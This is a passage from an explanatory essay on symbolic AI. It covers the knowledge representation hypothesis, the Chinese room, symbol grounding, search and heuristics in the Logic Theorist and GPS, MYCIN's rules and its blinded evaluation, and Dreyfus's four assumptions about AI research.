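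The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) set out a related idea in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*. He called it the knowledge representation hypothesis and said most AI researchers had adopted it. It holds that any intelligent mechanical process contains structures that outside observers naturally read as statements of what the process knows. It also holds that these structures help to cause the behaviour that displays this knowledge, and that they do so through their form alone, regardless of how observers interpret them.

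A program can be said to know that dinosaurs were warm-blooded if it answers questions about their habitat accordingly. If a programmer has typed the fact into the code as a comment, observers can read it, but it has no effect on the answers because the computer skips comments. If the program is a neural network in which nobody can find a part that expresses the fact, something in the network causes the right answers, but observers have no statement to read. The hypothesis requires a single structure that observers can read as a statement of the fact and that also causes the program to answer as it does.

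Smith distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that knowing necessarily involves such representations, from a weak version, that it is possible to build a knower that works this way. He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was sceptical even of the weak one. He adopted the hypothesis for his research only because he thought it deserved attention. He also thought nobody had an adequate theory of representation, and complained that no scheme for representing knowledge had gained much acceptance.

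Any one of these views can be true without the others. Newell and Simon's hypothesis doesn't require a system to contain anything that reads as a statement of fact, so a program made up entirely of procedures for particular tasks could satisfy it and still fail Smith's first condition. Fodor's theory is about how thinkers such as people actually think, and it doesn't settle whether every intelligent machine must work the same way. His inner sentences also have meanings of their own, whereas Smith's formulation mentions only the meanings that observers attribute, which leaves open whether the structures mean anything to the system.

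Dreyfus used "representationalism" for the view that all understanding, including everyday know-how, rests on an implicit system of beliefs in the mind. Someone could accept Fodor's account of beliefs but reject representationalism because, as Haugeland argued, skills such as cycling aren't a matter of beliefs. It is also possible to accept representationalism and hold that the beliefs belong to an immaterial soul. GOFAI depends on representationalism because its programs store knowledge as symbols that stand for facts and rules. If know-how doesn't consist of beliefs, adding more facts to a program won't give it know-how.

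### The Chinese room

All these accounts treat inner tokens as having meaning, or at least as open to interpretation. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer's tokens mean nothing to it, however well it performs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he was responding to claims that programs such as Schank's literally understood the sentences they responded to. In his 1980 paper *Minds Brains Programs*, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a set of instructions in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more symbols, which are in fact questions, and by following the instructions he passes out symbols that are correct answers. Nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, which he does by understanding them, and the contrast is meant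 to make it obvious that he understands nothing in Chinese.

Searle later stated the argument behind the Chinese room story in three premises. One is that programs are purely formal, meaning that they specify what to do with tokens by their shape, whatever device runs them. This is true of a program as a set of instructions, but a computer running it is a physical object, and some of the computer's states have regular causes and effects in the world. Newell and Simon's account of designation relies on those connections.

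Another premise is that syntax is not enough for semantics. Searle intended the Chinese room as a reminder of this. The double reading of ON also supports it, since the same derivation works whether its symbols are read as being about blocks or families. But in both cases nothing connects the tokens to actual blocks or families, so they don't show that tokens would lack meaning in a system that had such connections.

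The remaining premise is that minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things, such as Manhattan. It is the least controversial of the three. Together, the premises imply that running a program is not sufficient by itself for having a mind. Searle also concluded that minds are not computational systems at all, but this doesn't follow, because a mind might be a program together with the right connections to the world.

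In the interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland agreed that Searle in the room would not understand Chinese, but called this beside the point. "Nobody ever suggested that the processor would understand Chinese," he said. The hope was that a complex system containing the processor and the rules could understand it. Philosophers call this the systems reply. In *Procedural Reflection*, Smith blamed Searle for the same confusion. He noted that the part of LISP that works out 2 + 3 returns 5 without knowing that the numeral 2 denotes the number two. Smith added that when he thinks of sunsets, he is the one thinking of them, while at most some part of his mind inspects a representation.

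Searle's main answer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, was that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The system would then have no parts outside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. But the man would be like a computer running a virtual machine, and the two need not have the same abilities. He can sincerely report in English that he understands no Chinese while the process he is running produces answers in Chinese stating that it does. The philosopher David Cole similarly challenged our intuitions by imagining that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English, and they would be wrong. Such replies block Searle's proof but give no positive reason to think that the system understands.

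Searle's argument bears on the history of symbolic AI less than its fame suggests. It applies to any computer program, including a simulated neural network, so it gives no reason to prefer one approach to the other. It also assumes that the program works. Haugeland separated two ways of arguing that semantic engines aren't intelligent. One treats them as hollow shells that lack real understanding however well they behave. The other treats them as poor substitutes that will never behave well enough. He compared the first to claiming that no drink made from coal tar could be wine, whatever it tasted like, and the second to claiming that nobody can make coal tar taste like wine. Searle's argument is of the first kind. Dreyfus's complaint that the research stalled is of the second, which Haugeland thought much more promising, and it has to rest on what the programs could do.

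### Symbol grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's worry about meaning into a problem for engineers. The problem is how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself instead of coming from the people who read them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each entry led only to more characters, and would never get off what Harnad called the "symbol/symbol merry-go-round". A purely symbolic program seems to be in the same position, since its tokens are defined by their relations to other tokens.

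Harnad proposed that a system should connect some basic symbols to the world by recognising the things they stand for, and define the rest in terms of these. A system that can pick out horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from the description "horse with stripes" before it is shown one. He suggested that a neural network could learn to recognise the basic categories. The result would be a hybrid system in which symbol manipulation depends on non-symbolic abilities.

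Newell and Simon's best reply is that they had required this connection all along. By their definition, an expression designates an object only if it gives the system access to that object. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson therefore called it a mistake to criticise their hypothesis for ignoring grounding. But by the same definition, the tokens a, b and c in a program with no camera or arm designate nothing outside the computer, even if the programmer calls them blocks. The definition specifies what grounding requires but not how to build a machine that recognises a block in poor light.

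Haugeland had suggested a test for such connections. If a robot regularly produces a certain token when a rabbit runs past, an interpreter who reads the token as "a flaming giraffe" is probably wrong. A camera and an arm would also rule out reading a, b and c as the numbers 4, 3 and 2 in the earlier example. Searle replied to such proposals that a camera only delivers more symbols to the man in the room, who still doesn't know what they stand for. But his reply again concerns what the processor understands, while the proposal is about the whole robot.

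A different reply is that much of meaning doesn't depend on perception. Nobody has seen the number seven, for example. Haugeland's printing machine has no sensors, but we have good reason to interpret its tokens as numbers, because its output then consists of true equations. Grounding in the senses may be essential to the meaning of "rabbit" but can't fully explain the meaning of "seven", and a theory of meaning for machines would have to cover both.

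### Original and derivative intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, which has no special connection with intending to do things. The word "Paris" on a road sign is about Paris because people use it that way. Haugeland called intentionality "derivative" when it is borrowed like this and "original" when it doesn't come from anything else. He told Pagondiotis that until a few decades earlier most philosophers had assumed that only mental phenomena could have original intentionality. He introduced the distinction so that people could ask whether this was true.

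Searle's objection is, in effect, that a computer's tokens have only derivative intentionality, like those in a book. In 1981 Haugeland doubted that the comparison would hold for a good enough robot. A book does nothing in response to what is written in it, which is one reason to attribute the opinions in it to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and change them when it met contrary evidence, which would suggest that the opinions were its own.

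By 2006 he was asking for more, arguing in the interview that a claim can be about something only if it can be wrong about it, in a way that depends on the thing itself. In science this takes skilled experiments, theories that rule out some possible results, and people who care when results and theory conflict. Someone who didn't "give a damn", he said, couldn't be a scientist. Occasionally the conflict persists, and then scientists must be ready to give up the whole framework. He concluded that the kind of original intentionality distinctive of human beings requires the ability to take responsibility, and he was "quite confident" that computational machines lack it.

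Haugeland based this confidence on the claim that people can refuse a rule they have been given, while a computer can't refuse its highest-priority program. The obvious objection is that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just obeying a higher-priority rule. Haugeland called this "absurd, and even vile", but that doesn't refute it. If a robot did revise its theories whenever the evidence went against them, and gave up its framework when nothing else worked, he would still have to explain what it lacked.

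## Processing: search, heuristics and rules

A program whose symbols stand for the right things still has to get from its stored expressions to the one that answers a question. With the toy blocks this took a step or two, and there was little choice about which rule to apply. In most problems many rules apply at every step, and most of them don't lead to a solution. Newell and Simon's second hypothesis, after the one about symbols, was therefore that a symbol system solves problems by search. Search means generating possible solutions and changing them step by step until one works.

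### Search and its cost

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a set of discs of different sizes. In the three-disc version, the discs start on peg A in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole pile to peg C, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A state is an arrangement of the discs. There are 27 states, because each disc can be on any of the three pegs and the discs on a peg can be in only one order. An operator is an action that turns one state into another, in this case moving the top disc of one peg to another peg. The goal is the state the program has to reach. A search tree has the starting state at its root and a branch for each operator that applies there. Each branch leads to another state, which branches in the same way.

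The shortest solution takes seven moves. At most three moves are legal at any point, so a computer can instantly try every sequence of seven moves, of which there are fewer than 1,500.

Chess is different because a typical position has about 35 legal moves, which gives 1,225 ways to play one move by each side. There are about 1.5 million lines of play four moves deep (two by each side) and about 2.25 trillion eight moves deep. A computer that checked a million lines a second would take a second and a half to search four moves deep and 26 days to search eight. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware helps only a little, since a machine a thousand times faster searches not quite two moves deeper in the same time.

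Alpha-beta pruning shortens a search without making the chosen move any worse. Once a chess program finds that one reply to a move would lose it the queen, it can reject that move without examining the other replies, provided it already has a better move. In the best case, this cuts the eight-move search from 2.25 trillion lines to about 3 million. But the best case requires the program to examine the strongest moves first, and it has to guess which those are before it searches.

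The guesses come from heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but guarantee nothing. "Look at captures first" is a safe one, because a bad guess only wastes time. "Ignore moves that lose the queen" saves far more time, but a program that follows it will miss the occasional queen sacrifice that forces checkmate. Newell's table of the field's disputes lists "heuristics versus algorithms" among those that isolated AI within computer science between 1955 and 1965. An algorithm here means a procedure that is sure to reach the answer.

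### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist, Newell, Simon and Shaw's first program, searched for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove towards five axioms and any theorems it had already stored. Its simplest method, substitution, looked for a stored expression that turned into the theorem when other expressions replaced its variables. If that failed, the program could look for a stored expression of the form "A implies B", where B was the theorem, and try to prove A instead. To prove "A implies C", it could also find "A implies B" in its store and then try to prove "B implies C". These last two methods replaced one problem with another, so the tree of problems could keep growing.

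One of the early theorems in *Principia* is that if p implies not-p, then not-p. The proof starts from the axiom that if p or p, then p. Substituting not-p for p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" means "p implies not-p", which completes the proof.

The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 and failed on the other 14, mostly because it ran out of time or memory. According to Chauvet's *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), the program's admirers considered its proof of theorem 2.85 more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's own. This was a real achievement for a machine of the 1950s, although elementary logic is an unusually tidy domain.

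### Means and ends

The Logic Theorist's methods were specific to logic. With the General Problem Solver, or GPS, the three men tried to separate a general strategy from the details of each task. The programmer gave GPS the task's states, its operators, the kinds of difference that could exist between two states, and a table showing which operators reduce which differences. GPS then used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked the most important difference and chose an operator that would reduce it. If GPS couldn't yet apply that operator, it set a subgoal of reaching a state in which it could.

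Suppose the programmer ranks the differences in the Tower of Hanoi by size of disc, largest first. The program compares the start with the goal and finds that the large disc is on A when it should be on C. The operator that removes this difference is "move the large disc from A to C", but the other two discs are in the way, so the program sets the subgoal of getting both onto B. The medium disc is the more important obstacle because it is larger, but it can't move while the small disc is on top of it. The small disc has to go to C, because on B it would block the medium disc. That move is possible immediately, so the program moves the small disc to C, the medium disc to B, and the small disc onto the medium one. The large disc can then go to C.

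The program compares again. The medium disc is on B, under the small disc, and should be on C. The program moves the small disc to A, the medium disc to C and the small disc to C, bringing the total to seven moves. Each subgoal leads to the next useful move, so the program tries no dead ends.

However, much of the program's success came from the programmer's ranking of the discs. If the programmer had ranked the smallest disc first, the program would have started by moving it to C, its final position. The program would then have had to take the small disc off C to make room for the medium one, and undo both placements before it could move the large disc. GPS also solved problems in symbolic logic and trigonometry, but it did not scale up to much larger problems because its subgoals multiplied too.

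### Thinking aloud

To test GPS as a theory of human problem-solving, Newell and Simon asked a student to turn one logical expression into another using a list of twelve rewriting rules. The student thought aloud, and an experimenter applied the rules he asked for. Newell and Simon then gave GPS the same problem, had it print each goal it set and each operator it tried, and compared this trace with the transcript of the student's words.

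In the best-known comparison, the student first thought of using a rule that would delete half of the expression, but rejected it because he would lose a letter he needed. He then turned to a connective that had to change. GPS also rejected the rule, for much the same reason, and moved on to the connective. Later the student remarked that he should have applied an earlier rule to only one side, and he went back and corrected the step, whereas GPS applied the rule again to the expression it had reached. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in the program corresponded to the student's correction. They still concluded that, although they had explained only a small fragment of behaviour, "the depth of the explanation is striking" (quoted in Chauvet).

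According to Chauvet, Dreyfus argued in his 1965 paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that people working on cognitive simulation assumed, without argument, that human and machine information processing involve the same elementary processes. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus examined the empirical evidence for this assumption and returned to the method behind the research. Someone who already makes the assumption will see every match between trace and transcript as confirmation and every mismatch as a detail yet to be programmed. Without the assumption, a partial match shows only that the student and the program considered some of the same rules in a similar order. A student who saw at a glance which part of the expression was wrong could produce the same transcript as a program that went through a checklist of differences. Dreyfus took the student's correction as a sign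 that the student was doing something other than searching.

The objection is right about what a match can prove, but the match is still some evidence, because the student and the program are unlikely to have considered and rejected the same rules by chance. GPS also specified exactly how a goal could produce a next step, a detailed mechanism that rival theories lacked. Anderson (1993) notes that the psychologist Edward Tolman saw that goals were crucial but had no coherent theory of how they lead to action. A critic complained that Tolman had left his rat "buried in thought". Anderson thought that Newell and Simon's conception still framed research on problem-solving more than thirty years later.

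A better reason for caution is that the central mechanism of GPS came from a transcript of this kind. If the programmers had added a routine for correcting earlier steps, the trace would have fitted better, but only to behaviour they had already seen. Predicting the steps of new people on new kinds of problem would have been more impressive. Dreyfus conceded that this objection did not count against the weaker claim that a computer could reproduce intelligent behaviour by other processes, which he attacked on separate grounds.

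### Rules in MYCIN

GPS had a powerful strategy but contained almost no knowledge of any subject. Expert systems instead paired a simple method of inference with a great many facts from one specialism. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating blood infections and later meningitis. It had 200 rules when Shortliffe (1976) described it in *Details of the Consultation System*, and almost 500 by 1978.

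MYCIN's knowledge consisted mostly of production rules, each of which pairs conditions with a conclusion or action. RULE037, for example, applies when an organism's identity is uncertain. If the organism is gram-negative (it doesn't hold the violet stain that laboratories use to classify bacteria), rod-shaped and aerobic, the rule concludes that there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, and attaches the number 0.8 to this conclusion.

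The program that worked out who was Carl's grandparent reasoned forwards, from facts to whatever followed from them. MYCIN reasoned backwards, starting with a goal and looking for rules whose conclusions would settle it, much as the Logic Theorist did. Every consultation began with a single goal rule, which was roughly that if some organism requires treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To find out whether any organism required treatment, MYCIN used RULE090, under which an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. It then had to establish whether the organism was significant, and it had five rules for that. Under one of them, an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could infer where a sample came from, so MYCIN asked the doctor.

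The questions therefore depended on the patient. If the answer about the site showed that a rule didn't apply, MYCIN dropped that rule and never asked about its other conditions. It asked for laboratory results directly, but tried to infer anything that a doctor would also have to infer. A doctor could type WHY to see the reasoning behind a question. Shortliffe admits that the order of the questions was somewhat arbitrary, and that doctors were annoyed when the basic ones didn't come first. The team fixed this by making the program ask certain standard questions at the start.

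### Adding up uncertain evidence

The numbers attached to MYCIN's conclusions were certainty factors, which ran from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). MYCIN multiplied the certainty of a rule's least certain condition by the rule's own factor. If a doctor was only 0.7 certain that an organism was rod-shaped, and RULE037's other conditions held for certain, the rule supported its conclusion to degree 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

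When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors X and Y, MYCIN combined them as X + Y(1 − X). Suppose one rule supports a diagnosis of streptococcus with 0.6 and another supports it with 0.4. After the first rule, 0.4 of the distance to certainty remains. The second rule closes 0.4 of that distance, so the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. Taking the rules in the other order gives the same answer, and the total can't exceed 1 however much partial evidence is added.

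Members of the project described some awkward consequences of the formula in a later chapter, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Weak evidence accumulates quickly, so ten rules with a factor of only 0.3 each give a total of about 0.97. Opposing evidence was a worse problem. At first MYCIN kept separate totals for and against a hypothesis and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total in favour to 0.999, and then a single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199. MYCIN disregarded any result that did not exceed 0.2, so one rule could cancel all the others. The team changed the formula in about 1977 so that the same evidence gave about 0.99. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that the original definition of the factors was also inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine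 them.

Yet these flaws hardly affected the advice. In 1979 two members of the group, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. When the scale for positive evidence had only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, MYCIN's list of likely organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but its recommended treatment changed in only three. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes this stability partly to the fact that a single drug often works against many organisms. It also suggests that the information about bacteria in the rules mattered much more than the arithmetic.

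### A blinded trial

Those ten cases came from the most careful test of MYCIN's advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with specialists at choosing drugs for meningitis before the laboratory has identified the cause, a task on which even specialists disagree. A doctor who didn't know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, making sure they included viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all worked from the same written summaries. The human participants had no time limit and could use any reference books they liked. The tenth set of prescriptions was what the patients had actually received.

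Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that a computer had written any of them. For each case, the evaluators first recommended their own treatment and then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. With eight evaluators and ten cases, every prescriber received 80 ratings.

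| Prescriber | Acceptable or equivalent (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

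MYCIN received the highest overall rating. Its lead over the best of the Stanford specialists was only two ratings out of 80, far too small to show that it was better, but it clearly performed at their level. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable cause, but they prescribed less selectively. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight one drug or none would have been enough.

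Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Yu had also worked on the meningitis rules himself, though the blinding and the outside evaluators protect against most of the possible bias. All the scores are low because the cases were hard and the evaluators often disagreed. For example, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone for one patient, as four of the evaluators did, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN down. Still, the trial is good evidence that a few hundred explicit rules can match experts in a narrow field. It did not test whether doctors would use the program or whether using it would help patients.

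### What the programmer has to supply

MYCIN never saw a patient. In one case, an important clue to tuberculous meningitis was that the patient had had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before going to hospital. Yu and colleagues fairly credit the program with not overlooking this, but someone else had asked about the symptoms and written down the answer. In an ordinary consultation, the doctor collected such information and entered it in response to MYCIN's questions. To find out whether the patient had meningitis, the program used a yes-or-no question, because an open question might have drawn a reply such as "a meningeal inflammation that is probably of infectious origin", which it would have had to interpret.

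The team had also decided in advance what MYCIN could ask about. The 1975 version had 65 clinical parameters, such as the site of a culture or the shape of an organism, and most had a fixed range of possible values. The program represented a patient as a set of values for these parameters. Shortliffe noted that this description would be complete only if the parameters covered everything clinically relevant, which he called "a dubious assumption at present".

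The older programs depended on their programmers in the same way. Describing the Tower of Hanoi as 27 states leaves out the discs' weight and colour, and the possibility of lifting two at once, which a child might try. GPS's strategy was general, but before it could start on each new problem, people had to decide which facts mattered, which actions were available and which differences to reduce first.

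Newell and Simon could reply that choosing a description is just another problem that a program could solve by search. Nothing in this record rules that out. But such a program would need a stock of possible descriptions and a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Somebody would have to supply both, unless the program could learn them.

Clancey raised a related worry in a message to the MYCIN group in February 1976, which *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints. Yu was writing meningitis rules that each contributed a small amount of evidence, and he relied on the formula to add them up. Clancey objected that a doctor looks at the findings together. A doctor who saw several small signs of a fungal infection in a patient taking corticosteroids might ask why the patient was on those drugs, and the answer could change the diagnosis. MYCIN would simply add up the evidence, unless somebody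 had already written a rule for that question.

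## The four assumptions Dreyfus found in AI research

In the mid-1960s, researchers expected programs such as GPS to develop into general intelligence, although people still had to choose the facts and possible actions for each new problem. Hubert Dreyfus thought the results did little to justify their confidence. He attributed it to four assumptions, about the brain, the mind, knowledge and the world, which he argued they had never defended.

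### From a RAND paper to a book

While Dreyfus was teaching philosophical theories of knowledge and perception at MIT, his students told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete, because Minsky's laboratory was on its way to building a machine that could know and perceive on its own. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, recounts that Dreyfus began discussing computers with his brother Stuart, who worked at RAND, and that RAND then recruited Dreyfus to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer of RAND thought he was hiring an impartial critic. Dreyfus delivered a scathing paper, which Armer delayed before deciding that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it. Newell and Simon objected, but RAND released the paper in December 1965.

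In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case begun with a dramatic success and then met unexpected difficulties. The cyberneticist W. R. Ashby had praised a program for a new proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, which he said the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. Dreyfus thought setbacks discouraged nobody because of an "associationist assumption", that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate operations. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he replaced this with four assumptions, which he called biological, psychological, epistemological and ontological.

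He presented the result as a shift in the burden of proof. If the optimism rested only on these assumptions, and nobody had good grounds for them, then people should judge the field by its results, which looked poor to him. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in November 1973, took him to be arguing that AI's aims were unattainable. Dreyfus protested that he had explicitly denied offering a proof of impossibility. In the letters the magazine printed the following June, Williams apologised for not making this clear but doubted whether Dreyfus had kept to his denial. The doubt was reasonable, since Dreyfus wrote in the 1965 paper that a boundary to progress exists, "near or far off", and promised in the book to show why nobody can program the human form of life. But he meant only digital computers, and saw no reason in principle why engineers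 couldn't build an intelligent robot from components enough like our own.

### Discrete operations in the brain

The biological assumption is that at some level, usually that of the neurons, the brain processes information in discrete operations, using some biological equivalent of on/off switches. It seemed plausible because a neuron either fires or doesn't. Dreyfus answered that this doesn't settle how the brain represents anything. The clicks of a Geiger counter are all-or-nothing too, but the user reads their rate, which can vary continuously. The brain would be digital only if each pulse corresponded to a step in its information processing. John von Neumann, one of the inventors of the modern computer, had already suggested in 1956 that nerve fibres convey meaning partly through the density of pulses over time. Dreyfus added that even a digital brain might be wired like Rosenblatt's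 perceptron and contain nothing like a program of heuristic rules.

All this is sound, but symbolic AI can do without the assumption. Newell and Simon explicitly declined to assume that brains and computers had similar hardware, and Haugeland's dominoes show that they didn't need that similarity. But supporters of symbolic AI could no longer argue that evolution had already produced intelligence with digital switches and that engineers only had to do it again.

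### Formal rules in the mind

The psychological assumption is that the mind operates on bits of information by following formal rules. This is close to Haugeland's claim that reasoning is automatic symbol manipulation. Newell and Simon needed this assumption because they wanted to explain human thinking, but someone who only wants a working program does not need it.

Dreyfus complained that the word "information" made the assumption look more obvious than it was. In Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory, a bit records which of two equally likely alternatives occurred, and the meaning of the message is irrelevant. The answer to a marriage proposal carries one bit if yes and no are equally likely, the same as a coin toss. So the fact that people take in meaningful information and act on it doesn't show that their minds process bits.

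He also doubted that psychologists could describe any such processing coherently. Fodor had asked how people recognise a melody such as "Lilliburlero" when different performances consist of physically different tones. He concluded that listeners must apply very abstract concepts to the incoming sounds through complicated mental operations. Dreyfus asked what these operations were supposed to take as input. If it is sound waves, the brain transforms their energy and a physiologist may one day describe how, but nobody hears frequencies. If it is the notes as people hear them, they already sound like the melody and there is nothing left to work out. Dreyfus thought psychologists had invented a third level, between physics and experience, because they needed one for their science.

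This dilemma overlooks the possibility that physical states in the brain carry information that nobody experiences. The physical states of a computer that recognises tunes carry information in this way. An engineer can describe the computer's voltages, but can also correctly say that it works out the interval between each note and the next, which stays the same when the tune changes key. Dreyfus conceded that it makes sense to describe a computer at a level above its transistors, and that psychologists may use the computer as a model if they treat it as a hypothesis. Whether the brain has such a level is therefore an empirical question, and introspection is poor evidence. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft reply to the RAND paper, pointed out that his vision of a clear blue sky contains no sign of the separate receptors in his retina.

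Fodor also argued that there "appears to be no alternative" to unconscious mental operations for explaining why what people perceive differs so much from the physical input. This is the "what else could it be?" defence, which holds that people plainly recognise tunes, something must bring this about, and rule-governed operations are the only mechanism anyone has described in detail.

Dreyfus replied that some devices reach a result without going through any steps. For example, if several routes of different resistance connect two points, current flows through all of them at once, and the strongest current marks the easiest route without anything in the circuit comparing the routes one by one. He said that insisting the brain must be computing is as absurd as insisting the planets must be solving differential equations to stay in orbit.

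In the book he went further and objected to the idea of "producing" behaviour, because it suggests that anything not produced in some definite way must happen by magic. Williams answered that if nothing definite produced a piece of behaviour on a given occasion, it would indeed be magic. Williams was right that intelligent behaviour must have a cause, but the circuit also produces its result in a definite way, without rules or symbols. The "what else could it be?" defence, like Newell and Simon's appeal to the lack of rival theories, therefore works only until somebody describes another mechanism. In 1972 Dreyfus had suggestions about what such a mechanism might be like, but no working example.

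### Rules that describe and rules that produce

The epistemological assumption is that all knowledge can take the form of logical relations. Dreyfus divided it into two claims. The first is that formal rules can describe any behaviour that isn't arbitrary, whether or not people follow those rules. The second is that a computer can use the rules to reproduce the behaviour. As Brey notes, all versions of symbolic AI share this assumption, and if it were true, they could succeed even if the psychological assumption were false. McCarthy also relied on it, but he needed only a weaker version, because a machine might be generally intelligent without reproducing everything people do.

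Dreyfus used cycling to illustrate the difference between describing behaviour and producing it. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into a curve. For a given lean, the curve's sharpness should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed its radius should be four times as large. This rule describes what a successful cyclist achieves but doesn't explain how, since few cyclists have heard of it.

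An engineer could nevertheless build the rule into a machine that measured its speed and lean and steered accordingly. A rule that only described how people behave would then produce a machine's behaviour, as AI researchers hoped would happen in general. Dreyfus therefore needed a reason why the method should fail elsewhere, and he found it in language. Chomsky and his colleagues had written formal rules that separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but these rules don't determine what a speaker means on a particular occasion. In a conversation about promising authors, "The idea is in the pen" makes good sense, although it breaks the usual rules for "in". A listener notices that the phrase is odd and understands it anyway, whereas a program, according to Dreyfus, can only apply its rules or guess blindly.

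Strict rules can handle ambiguity. Papert observed that the letter *x* can be definite as a symbol while the number it stands for remains undetermined. A program can also store several readings of "in", attach a weight to each, as MYCIN did with its diagnoses, and wait for more evidence before choosing. But somebody has to supply the possible readings, and the one the program needs may be one that nobody has written down yet.

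Turing granted that nobody could write rules for what a person should do in every circumstance, but he saw no such reason to doubt that laws govern what a person will do. A human body obeys the laws of physics, and a computer can in principle solve the equations. Dreyfus accepted this, but thought it a mistake to equate the movements of a body with meaningful actions. A computer that simulated the brain's chemistry would be processing information about ions, not about authors and pens. If obeying laws that a computer can solve made something a Turing machine, he said, boats and planes would be Turing machines too.

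Dreyfus also suggested that simulating a brain might be physically impossible. H. J. Bremermann had calculated that no system can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. This limit rules out some exhaustive searches, but it is a weak argument against simulating a brain. A brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ connections. A program that updated a million numbers for each connection a million times a second would make 10²⁶ updates a second, far below the limit.

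Williams thought Dreyfus had conceded more than he realised. If scientists understood a nervous system well enough to build one, they would know how its structure produces its behaviour, and Williams saw no reason in principle why they couldn't then model it on a digital machine. In the 1974 letters, Haugeland replied that the brain might not have separable components with definite functions, because its parts and processes might blend into one another. Williams agreed that it would be rash to rule this out. Even if Haugeland was wrong, the machine Williams imagined would not be GOFAI, since its symbols would stand for bits of nervous tissue. Williams's argument therefore challenges the title of Dreyfus's book, *What Computers Can't Do*, more than its case against symbolic programs.

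### Rules for applying rules

Dreyfus took a more general argument from the later work of Wittgenstein. Using a rule correctly depends on recognising the situation it is meant for. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used the sentence "The box was in the pen" to argue against machine translation. A program has to choose between a writing pen and a child's playpen, so a programmer might tell it to pick whichever is big enough to hold a box. But Dreyfus pointed out that if someone whispers the sentence in a James Bond film, the box may well be in a fountain pen. The program then needs a rule for recognising spy stories, and that rule will have exceptions too. If applying a rule always required a further rule, nobody could ever apply one.

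People do apply rules, so the regress must stop somewhere. For Wittgenstein, it stops when what to do next is simply evident from what we are doing and the way of life we share with others. In a computer, it stops at the hardware, which responds to a hole in a punched card without needing a rule to interpret it. Dreyfus granted this, so the regress doesn't rule out machines that follow rules. But it does mean that a machine that works entirely by rules has to start from data that need no interpretation, and that someone must define playpens and spy stories in terms of such data.

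Williams wanted to know more about the facts of human life that are supposed to end the regress. Dreyfus hadn't said whether they concern the whole species or differ between cultures, which made them sound mysterious. Williams saw no reason to think they couldn't be explained, and if someone could explain them, a programmer might build them into a machine, at least in a simplified but adequate form. This is a good answer to the charge of impossibility, but it gave little help to programmers in 1973, who had no such explanation to work from.

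### A world of separate facts

The ontological assumption is that the world consists of logically independent facts, and that everything essential to intelligent behaviour can be stated in terms of these facts, regardless of the situation. Dreyfus considered it the deepest of the four assumptions, because a program can start from data that need no interpretation only if the world contains such data.

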